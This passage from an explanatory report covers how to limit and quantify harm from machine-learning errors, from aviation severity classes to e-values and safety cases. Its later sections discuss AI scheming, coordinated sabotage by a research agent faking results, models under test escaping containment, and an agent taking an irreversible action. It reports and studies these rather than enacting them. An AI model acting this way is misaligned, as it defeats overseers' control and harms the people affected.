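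They separate this from strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. If the car's only options were the fence and the collision, it did no strict harm, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle, in which case the harm was strict. The definition does not settle the dispute, but it makes clear that he and the manufacturer disagree about which options to include.

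Beckers and colleagues also object to measuring harm from a default action. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction, the measured harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute for models like the one for drug doses. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable, but expect the models people use to judge harm to be small.

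Some statisticians reject counterfactual definitions of harm for treatment decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that even an ideal randomised trial generally cannot show how many patients a treatment harms in this sense, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. If 80% recover with treatment and 50% without, the share who died but would otherwise have lived could be anything from zero to 20%. They describe an alternative definition, under which a treatment is harmful if patients with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. Under that definition, neither of the two treatments is harmful.

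Avoiding counterfactual harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment never kills anyone but has a recovery rate of 79%. A doctor with λ above 0.1 would choose it over treatment 2 and accept one more death per hundred patients. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the use of counterfactual outcomes in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that followers of the two approaches will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings, though the choice between 79% and 80% is presumably controversial.

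In some systems the counterfactual is easier to determine. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives an expert a short list of possible answers and requires the expert to pick one. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. If shortening a list never makes an expert miss an answer that is still on it, as the paper assumes, harm occurs exactly when the expert is right alone and the list omits the true answer. Developers can count such cases from the experts' unaided answers, before anyone uses the software, and conformal risk control can keep the frequency of harm below a chosen limit.

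Nobody can verify that assumption, because it concerns what the same expert would have done in two situations. A weaker version, about average success rates, can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm. The researchers also found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two studies with human participants. Their limit applies to how often harm occurs, so a slightly wrong diagnosis counts the same as a fatal one.

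### When the stakes change after the test

Even a well-chosen loss can be out of date by the time the results come in. Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and plans to put it in a thousand cars if it passes. The test goes so well that the company decides on a million cars. If the detector is bad after all, approving it does a thousand times as much harm as it would have under the original plan.

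In a classical test, the null hypothesis is the claim the tester hopes to reject, and rejecting it when it is true is a type-I error. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as favourable to rejection as the one observed. A tester who decides in advance to reject whenever the p-value is at most 5% will make a type-I error at most 5% of the time. This guarantee does not by itself justify a bolder decision when the p-value turns out to be very small.

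Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows what goes wrong. Health officials are testing a vaccine and can leave things as they are, vaccinate everyone over 60, vaccinate everyone over 40, or vaccinate the whole population. If the vaccine does not work well enough, these choices cost 0, 20, 100 and 500 units. The officials want the expected cost in that case to be at most 1 unit, so they take the boldest action for which the p-value times the cost is at most 1. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected cost is

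(1/20 − 1/100) × 20 + (1/100 − 1/500) × 100 + (1/500) × 500 = 2.6

Each of the three programmes would have an expected loss of exactly 1 unit if it were the only alternative to doing nothing. With all three available, the losses add up, and with enough further options the expected loss can grow without limit.

The same thing can happen when the officials have only one programme to accept or refuse, if someone chooses it after seeing the data. Suppose they consider the over-60s programme when the p-value is above 0.02, the over-40s programme when it is between 0.001 and 0.02, and vaccination for all when it is lower still. Each decision looks like an ordinary test with its own fixed limit. The officials would accept the over-60s programme at p-values from 0.02 to 0.05, the over-40s programme from 0.001 to 0.01, and vaccination for all below 0.001, so the expected cost is

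(0.05 − 0.02) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.001) × 100 + 0.001 × 500 = 2

This is twice the limit. (Grünwald gives 3, but that sum also charges for the over-40s programme at p-values from 0.01 to 0.02, where the rule would refuse it.)

Grünwald's solution is to replace the p-value with an e-value, a number S that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are therefore evidence against it. If the acceptable expected cost is ℓ, the rule is to take the boldest action whose cost, if the null hypothesis is true, is at most S × ℓ. The proof takes one line:

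expected cost ≤ E[S × ℓ] = ℓ × E[S] ≤ ℓ

This holds no matter how many actions there are or who proposes them after seeing the data, as long as the testers chose the formula for S beforehand.

The carmaker could start with S = 1, multiply it by 1.0009 for each pedestrian the detector finds, and divide it by 10 for each one it misses. These factors compare a detector that misses 1 in 10,000 with one that misses 1 in 1,000. The average factor is 1 if the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000 and lower if the rate is higher, so S is a valid e-value. After 10,000 independent pedestrian encounters with one miss, S is about 810.

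Suppose the harm from a bad detector is proportional to the number of cars that have it, and the company accepts an expected harm equal to that of putting a bad detector in 100 cars. It may then use the detector in about 81,000 cars. With no misses, the limit would be about 810,000, still short of a million. The company could then test further, because e-values remain valid when testers continue after seeing the results. About 230 more pedestrians without a miss would be enough.

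The company still has to state how much harm each decision could do. If the harm from a wrong approval has no upper limit, no finite e-value can justify the approval.

Grünwald proves that, under mild conditions, the only rules worth considering in this setting are based on e-values. Any other rule that keeps the expected cost within the limit is never better than some e-value rule and sometimes worse. In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2026, first posted in 2025), Chugg, Lardy and colleagues study tests with a yes-or-no result. Their stricter standard rules out a test if another has a lower expected loss from failing to reject a false null hypothesis. The remaining tests are also based on e-values. When the loss is fixed in advance, their theory reduces to the classical one.

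In exchange for this flexibility, the testers limit the expected loss from a wrong approval instead of its probability. Chugg and colleagues note that Bayesian methods, which start from a prior probability for each hypothesis, handle late changes in the loss without special tools but cannot give an error guarantee that is independent of the prior. A practical drawback of e-values is that statisticians began to develop them systematically only in 2019, and Grünwald wrote in 2024 that an enormous range of problems had p-values but no e-values yet.

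### Predictions that leave the loss open

Developers can also have the model output probabilities and leave the choice of loss to whoever makes the decision. For this to work, the probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that a pedestrian is present in 1% of the encounters where the detector assigns a 1% chance of one. Delseny and colleagues warn that a classifier's scores often look like probabilities but don't match any real frequency.

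Calibration alone guarantees very little. Pedestrians are present in 1 in 1,000 encounters, so a detector that outputs a probability of 1 in 1,000 every time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the car tell which encounters involve a pedestrian.

Multicalibration is a stronger condition. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) informally describes it as predictions that are unbiased at each predicted value, both overall and within each of many overlapping groups. For the detector, the groups might be encounters at night, in rain or near schools. A constant prediction would fail this condition because pedestrians are more common near schools than on highways.

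*Omnipredictors* (2021) shows what this makes possible. Pick a family of simpler models to compete against, and train one predictor that is suitably multicalibrated with respect to that family. When someone later supplies a loss, take the predicted probability p for each case and choose the action t that minimises

p × (loss of t if the answer is positive) + (1 − p) × (loss of t if it is negative)

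The result is nearly as good as the best model in the family for that loss, even though nobody knew the loss during training. The calculation uses only the prediction for the case at hand, so it takes much less computation than training a new model. A carmaker could change the penalty for a needless stop after release without changing the network.

The guarantee has limits that matter for severe harm. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), the original theorem covers losses that are convex, bounded and Lipschitz (a small change in the action can change the loss only by a proportionately small amount). It therefore excludes a loss without a maximum. It allows a maximum of 10,000, but the guarantee of "nearly as good" is then weaker, because the permitted shortfall grows with the steepness of the loss. An approximation that adds 0.001 units of harm per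 encounter when a miss counts as 1 unit could add 10 units when a miss counts as 10,000, which is as much harm per encounter as missing every pedestrian.

The losses in *Omnipredictors* also depend only on the true answer and the action, and leave out the situation, which Varshney wanted to include. A carmaker that wanted to count misses at high speed as more harmful could probably do so by including speed bands among the groups and applying a separate loss in each. It would then need enough pedestrian encounters in every band to check the probabilities there.

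## How do safety standards set error limits by severity?

Aircraft regulators sort failures into classes by how bad the consequences would be and limit how often each class may occur. A manufacturer therefore cannot offset an extra crash with fewer nuisance alarms, as it could if regulators limited only the total expected harm.

### The aviation scale

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the limits for large airliners. They apply to failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in or near it, such as a loss of braking, regardless of which combination of faults causes them.

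| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

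The figures are orders of magnitude, so a calculated probability of 3 in a billion may still be acceptable for a catastrophic condition. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. And it will not accept a calculation of one in a billion if experience indicates that the event can happen.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Because it was impractical to check that total across every hazard at once, they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one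 per billion hours. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions, all at the limit, would exceed the intended total tenfold. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed to meet both it and the rule about single failures have proved acceptably safe in service.

The scale also stops at two deaths, so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill four hundred.

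Delseny and colleagues classed a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and needless braking as major. If a car has 100 encounters an hour, a detector that errs once in 10,000 encounters will err once every 100 hours. Under the aviation limits, that would be 1,000 times too often for detector A, whose errors only cause needless braking, and 10 million times too often for detector B, whose errors are all missed pedestrians. Neither would pass, but the limits distinguish between them even though their error rates are the same.

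Carmakers use a different scheme, from the functional-safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers grade each hazard on severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm). The three grades determine a level from A to D, or none if ordinary quality management is enough. A hazard gets level D only if it has the worst grade on all three, and improving any one of them by a single grade lowers it to C. The level determines how rigorous the development must be. It also limits the rate of dangerous failures from random hardware faults, which at level D must be below one in 100 million hours. That limit does not cover a detector that fails to recognise a pedestrian while its hardware is working perfectly.

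### From a severity class to a limit on misses

Aviation standards treat ordinary software similarly. Pai explains that they assign failure probabilities to hardware, but for code they require a more rigorous development process when a failure would be more severe. Pai expects regulators to require both failure probabilities and a rigorous process for learned components, and works out how a severity class could be translated into a limit on a neural network's misses.

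The example is part of an emergency braking system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted part of an airport. A camera films the way ahead, and a neural network looks for a No Entry sign in each image. The system alerts the crew if the network finds a sign in at least 6 of 12 successive images.

There is little time for more images. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react and another 20 metres while braking. Detection must happen within 85 metres of the sign, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds.

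The derivation starts from the severity of a missing alert, which is a minor failure condition because pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves and the system only backs them up. The limit for a minor failure condition is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Faults elsewhere in the system can also prevent an alert, so the learned component is allowed only part of this rate, 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves that to 2 in 10,000 because an average flight passes two signs.

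Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. The system fails to give an alert if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is

Σ (12 choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(12 − j), summed from j = 7 to 12

The probability of a missing alert equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires a p of at most 0.1, which would lower the probability to about 5 in 100,000. An earlier assessment of the same system used a different approximation and accepted a p of 0.19, with 5 detections enough for an alert. By the binomial formula, those values would lead to a missing alert about 4 times in 10,000, twice the rate Pai allows.

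Learning theory comes in at the next step. When every image contains a sign, every error is a miss, so the 0.124 becomes a limit on the network's true error rate, and the 0.1 a limit on its error rate in testing. Pai sets the tolerance at half the gap between them, 0.012, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true and measured rates differ by more than that. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of test images:

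ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

All of these must be independent and representative of the signs the aircraft will pass. The analysis also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign, and that no data get lost or corrupted on the way. It leaves out false detections, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

### When misses come in runs

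The most important assumption is that misses are independent, but Pai acknowledges that the network's answers on successive images will be correlated. If the network always got all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, a p of 0.1 would mean a missing alert at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

Even slight dependence between misses of the same sign can put the system over its budget. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, and that the network misses the others in 9.9% of images, independently. The network's overall miss rate is just under 10%, so it meets the requirement. But the system would give no alert at about one sign in 950, five times the budget.

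Pai answers that the assumption is used only to set the requirements, and that testers must check them with realistic, correlated images. This defence is fair, because the budget of 2 in 10,000 remains a separate requirement. Testing whole approaches to signs would expose the faded ones, but by the no-errors bound, showing that the budget is met would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a missing alert. Pai also argues that a network that meets the derived limits meets the budget "by construction", since random misses fall between perfect detection and total failure. The faded signs are a counterexample for the limit on misses per image, because correlated misses can be worse than random ones.

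The table repeats the calculation for the other classes, with an error limit 100 times lower each time. The calculation depends more on independence as the failures become more severe.

| If a missing alert were | Budget | Highest miss rate per image, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 in 10,000 | 12% |
| Major | 2 in a million | 6% |
| Hazardous | 2 in 100 million | 3% |
| Catastrophic | 2 in 10 billion | 1.6% |

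A limit a million times lower reduces the permitted miss rate per image only from 12% to 1.6%, because seven independent misses in twelve images are so improbable. If misses are independent, a network that finds the sign in 98.4% of images could meet the catastrophic limit. In practice, fewer than 2 signs in 10 billion would also have to be so faded, dazzling or half hidden that the network misses them throughout an approach.

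### Error bounds inside a safety assessment

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops flight-control software, have studied the same problem together. Their first joint report, from 2020, uses a neural network that guides landings by camera as its example. EASA described the report as a first major step in defining "learning assurance", a process for building trained models that regulators could certify. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) continues the work with a system that spots other aircraft.

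In this process, developers first derive the data they need from the system's requirements, then train candidate models and choose one. They evaluate that model on test data not used in training. This yields a performance guarantee for unseen cases and a set of failure cases, and both go into the safety assessment.

The guarantee depends on other parts of the system. A monitor has to check during flight that the inputs are like those the developers planned for. Filtering and tracking combine the network's outputs over time, as Pai's 12-image rule does. The network also has to be converted to run on the aircraft's own hardware, which can change its behaviour, so Cima and colleagues make it a basic requirement that the guarantee still holds after conversion.

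Severity comes from a separate hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what each failure would do to the aircraft.

EASA's guidance on AI is unfinished. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from 2024, gives guidance for Level 1 and 2 applications, which assist people or cooperate with them. According to Pai, Issue 2 does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety objective. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 3 for comment by August 12. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

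Formal rules are also at the proposal stage. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. When the consultation on them opened, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented the first proposal and the proposed Issue 3 as its current approach to a conference of aviation authorities.

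### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Supporting the minor limit at 95% confidence takes 3,000 hours of operation without a failure, by the no-errors bound. The major limit takes 300,000 hours, the hazardous limit 30 million and the catastrophic limit 3 billion. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete 3 billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century, and a change to the software could restart the count. Simulators run faster than real time, but the result would then depend on whether they reproduce the very rare situations that cause catastrophic failures.

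Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that the standard statistical methods all lead to impossible amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester may believe after a long run without failure. If the tester starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

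t / (t + s)

After t hours without a failure, the odds of lasting another t hours are therefore even. A tester must see a billion hours without a failure before the odds of lasting a billion more are even. A tester who can test for only 1,000 hours could reach that level of confidence only by being almost as confident before the test began.

Engineers reach one in a billion for hardware by multiplying larger probabilities. In an FAA example, a catastrophe requires two failures. One can go unnoticed, but checks ensure that it is present at most a thousandth of the time. The other occurs once in a million flight hours. The probability of both together is therefore one in a billion per hour, and neither figure takes billions of hours to verify. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA also expects engineers to look for common causes, such as a fire or a maintenance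 mistake that could disable both parts.

Butler and Finelli considered whether the same method could work for software, with several teams writing separate versions of a program and the versions voting on each answer. They concluded that no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Measuring how often they fail together is as hard as measuring the failure rate of a single program that must be equally reliable. The same difficulty applies to two neural networks processing images of the same road, since glare may cause both to fail at once.

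The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. It allows manufacturers to rely on development assurance instead, which means showing that they set the right requirements, checked the design against them and contained the effects of faults. This evidence is a reason to trust the system, but it is not a measured failure rate.

### Stricter limits for the worst scenarios

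The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes setting error limits scenario by scenario. Developers would first list the situations the system will face, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway, and then collect enough training data to reach a chosen accuracy in each. The error rate would have to be much lower where errors could do more harm, and the report suggests cost-sensitive learning as a way to achieve this.

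Limits that differ by severity can save a lot of testing. Suppose a catalogue has 500 scenarios. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 in every one would take 30,000 error-free tests each, or 15 million in all. If only 20 scenarios could lead to serious harm, and 1 in 100 is good enough for the rest, the total falls to 744,000. (These figures give 95% confidence in each limit separately. Being 95% confident in all 500 at once takes about three times as many tests.)

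The catalogue is the weak point because, as the National Academies committee notes, a system on public roads will meet things its designers never thought of. The committee wants each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs. But engineers can test the detector only on kinds of unfamiliar input they already know about, and nobody can check before deployment that these resemble what the system will meet. The committee therefore wants developers to keep collecting data and retraining after release. It also wants a separate team to specify and collect the test data, so that the people who train the system don't also decide what counts as a fair test.

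In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes the committee's chair, George Pappas, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want errors of one in a billion. The comparison mixes units, because accuracy is a rate per case and the aviation limit is a rate per hour for a whole failure condition. Pai's network could miss one image in ten and still satisfy a minor limit, provided its misses were independent.

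### Severity in frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the stealth and awareness of its situation needed to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

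Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged this argument by the standards of older safety-critical industries. They found no formal definition of severe harm and no classification of harms by type, likelihood or ease of detection. They say a medical safety case would name specific patient outcomes, and one for a car would use a scale of injuries. They also found no numerical target for reducing risk, so a reader cannot tell how strong the evidence needs to be. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document in deciding to deploy the model or meant it only as research.

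In another 2025 paper, which Barrett and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left the threshold open. A fatal self-driving car crash would not count, because fatal crashes happen regularly, while human extinction clearly would. The company argued that society, not Google DeepMind, should judge anything in between. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers.

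Aviation partly supports both sides. Regulators set Concorde's limits, which fits the company's view that a developer should not decide alone what society will tolerate. But an aircraft manufacturer still has to state which class each failure belongs to, and the regulator can disagree.

To continue their review, Barrett and colleagues chose their own threshold, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They applied the carmakers' three factors. Severity was high by assumption. Exposure could also be high if "internal deployment" meant all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Controllability was uncertain, because a scheming model might get around its overseers. They concluded that the case needed much more rigorous evidence.

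Their own examples show how much a threshold matters. They dispute the claim that causing severe harm takes exceptional stealth by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 disabled 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, well above their threshold. A faulty software release in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, less than half the threshold.

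California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. According to Barrett and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures.

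An ordinary mistake could therefore do damage on this scale and still fall outside California's definition. If a hospital relied on a model that miscalculated a dose and sixty patients died, the death toll would be high enough, but the error would not seem to fit any of the listed behaviours. The definition also has no counterpart to the last column of the aviation table. It sets a minimum size for a catastrophe, but its only guide to how improbable one must be is the phrase "foreseeable and material".

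## Can the damage from an error be limited from outside the model?

Pai could treat a missing alert as a minor failure, and tolerate a network that misses one image in ten, because the pilots are also looking for the No Entry sign. That limit on the damage came from outside the network. Developers can create such limits on purpose by arranging the network's surroundings so that no single error can do much harm, even if the error rate stays the same. The expected harm is still at most ε × B, but engineers now choose the ceiling B instead of discovering it.

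### The low-stakes setting

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on this strategy. It starts from the low-stakes setting, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined in 2021 as one where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to the total value, k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T the number of decisions in all. The target is a total shortfall, or regret, of order

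ρ × k × √T

compared with a system that always does what its developers intend. ("Of order" means up to a constant factor.)

The √T comes from the theory of online learning, in which a model keeps learning while it is in use. Suppose the model's parameters start at a distance D from the best ones, and each update moves them by a step η times the slope of the loss, which never exceeds G. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, the total shortfall is at most

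D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The first term is large when the steps are small, because the model learns slowly, and the second is large when the steps are large, because the model overshoots. Their sum is smallest at η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG√T. The slope G is proportional to what is at stake in a decision, which is where the ρ comes from. Waiting k decisions for each update multiplies the shortfall by at most k. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the target is plausible but not proven. The target also requires a training objective that scores every decision correctly.

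In return, the developers no longer need test cases that resemble later use, which the error-rate bounds required. If the cases change, the system does badly until retraining corrects it.

Suppose a news site retrains its recommender every 1,000 decisions and makes 10 billion decisions in all. If we ignore the constant, the average shortfall per decision is ρ × 1,000/100,000, or 1% of the harm that the worst possible recommendation could do.

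The same formula is useless for the braking detector. Suppose 1,000 cars have 100 encounters each per day, and the manufacturer updates the software every ten days, so k is a million. With ρ at 10,000 units, ρk is 10 billion units, as much harm as 50,000 collisions with pedestrians. The bound on the average shortfall drops below 10,000 units per encounter only when T exceeds k², or a trillion encounters, which would take this fleet about 27,000 years. Until then, the detector could make the worst possible error at every encounter and still satisfy the bound. Daily updates would shorten the wait to about 270 years. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would equal the total at stake and the bound would be uninformative for any T.

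### Decisions that nobody can take back

The definition of ρ assumes that every later decision is good. Deleting a file therefore has a small ρ if the next step can restore it, and a large ρ if the file was the only copy.

Good average performance is not enough when failures are irreversible. Retraining corrects failures only after they happen, and a powerful system might do permanent damage before anyone could correct it, either in a situation that its training did not include or through a failure too improbable to show up in tests. Its developers would need a guarantee that even its worst failure would not be too bad. They could seek this inside the model, by searching for inputs that lead to catastrophe and training the model to handle them, but finding no more such inputs would not prove that none are left.

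### How many bad actions does a disaster take?

Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes setting to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. During training, two AI debaters argue over whether an answer is right, and a model that imitates human judges picks the winner. Debates and retraining continue while the agent is in use.

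The safety case contains four claims. The first is that training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game. The second is that a system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. The third is that continued training keeps that fraction below ε during use. The fourth is that an error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

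The last claim connects the error rate to harm. Because the few remaining errors could be deliberate parts of a coordinated plan, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as bad as it can be. They define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, such as a convincing paper with faked results. The developers have to show that Z is more than a few, and that the agent is unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run. To make sabotage harder, another version of the model checks the finished paper in repeated debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

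Buhl and colleagues also mention a version without a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. Its regret is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ε′ is the error rate that training guarantees. Divided by T, the first term shrinks as the system makes more decisions, but the second stays at ρε′. That is the error rate times the ceiling again, and no amount of further experience lowers it.

An example shows how much depends on Z. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε is 1 in 10,000, so that it makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, their number very nearly follows the Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. With Z = 5, the probability of reaching Z is

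1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

If the errors can depend on each other in any way, only Markov's inequality still applies, which bounds the probability of at least Z errors by the mean number of errors divided by Z, here 1/5, or 20%. An agent that makes five errors in one run out of five, and none in the others, reaches this limit, and its error rate is still 1 in 10,000.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance per run, independent errors | Highest chance per run, any dependence |
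|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

A system that plans its errors belongs in the last column, because if five acts of sabotage work only together, it has reason to commit all five or none. Assuming that every error is as bad as possible is therefore hard to reconcile with treating errors as independent. However, the 0.4% figure doesn't require full independence, only that the chance of an error on each action is at most ε whatever has happened earlier in the run. An error rate averaged over many runs doesn't establish that this condition holds.

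The figures are also for a single run. Two runs a day make 730 a year, and if each has a 0.4% chance of containing five or more errors, the chance that at least one does is about 93%. Cutting the error rate tenfold would lower the 0.4% to about 1 in 13 million, but the 20% only to 2%.

When one bad action is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per run is 63% even if errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in such high-stakes settings. The fourth claim is false there by definition, and the third fails because retraining after an error comes too late if that error was the catastrophe. They think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be outside the low-stakes setting, although early systems doing alignment research under careful conditions might be inside it.

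Apart from the conjecture that grave errors are easier for people to catch, their main suggestion for high-stakes settings is to apply the debate to candidate actions before the system carries any out. They think this might be enough to repair the third claim, but not all of the fourth.

### Limits on speed and force, and fallback controllers

A cap on speed lowers ρ directly. Kinetic energy and braking distance both grow with the square of the speed, so a car at 25 km/h has a quarter of the energy it has at 50 km/h. Suppose a slow shuttle uses the invented detector B. It hits one in 100 of the pedestrians the detector misses, instead of one in 20, and a collision does 20,000 units of harm instead of 200,000. A miss then does 200 units of harm on average, and the harm per encounter falls from 1 unit to 0.02, even though the detector makes the same errors.

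Engineers can also cap how hard the car brakes automatically, which makes a needless stop less dangerous for whoever is behind. But a car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, compared with about 11 metres at 9 m/s², so the cap also makes justified stops less effective. Both caps limit harm only if the limiter keeps working when the detector is wrong and the harm depends on speed or force. The second condition fails when the car stops in front of an ambulance, where it can do a lot of harm without moving.

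A fallback controller is a second program, simple enough that engineers can prove how it will behave. A monitor lets the learned controller drive as long as the fallback could still stop the car safely, and switches to the fallback just before a safe stop becomes impossible. The learned controller's errors then cannot cause a crash, however frequent they are, provided that the engineers have modelled the brakes and the road correctly, the monitor switches in time, and the sensors detect what is ahead. For emergency braking, the last condition is the hard one to meet, because the fallback will not stop for a pedestrian the sensors have missed.

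### Permissions, undo and backups

The most basic way to limit the damage from a software agent's errors is to restrict what it may access. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and control their privileges strictly. This assumes that someone knows which privileges a task requires, and that agents can't get around the restrictions. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several incidents from that summer in which models under test reached systems outside the environments meant to contain them.

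An agent's actions can also be made reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that before any destructive action, a system should save enough of its state to undo it. The rule covers only what the system controls, and *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions with outside effects, such as sending an email. In August 2026, ASD described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request and could not reverse the removal.

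*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exactly restoring an earlier state. There must be a full record of that state, whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A log of changes can meet only the first requirement.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how hard their effects are to undo. They put 333 in the safest class, which covers actions such as reading data, and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the class that is hardest to undo. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreed with about half, and rated nearly all the other tools as harder to undo than their draft labels indicated.

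The experiments also show that an undo can do damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had written since. Removing a table that the agent had added to a database could erase a row that someone else had put in it, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. Merging the old and new versions of a file kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

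Few agent systems offer any way to undo errors. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that can only correct their own stored facts, so even fewer can reverse an outside effect, such as a payment.

Backups are the last resort. They have to be separate from the original, so that no single event, such as one delete command, can destroy both. They also need to be recent, and someone must have checked that restoring them works.

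### Two deletions in 2026

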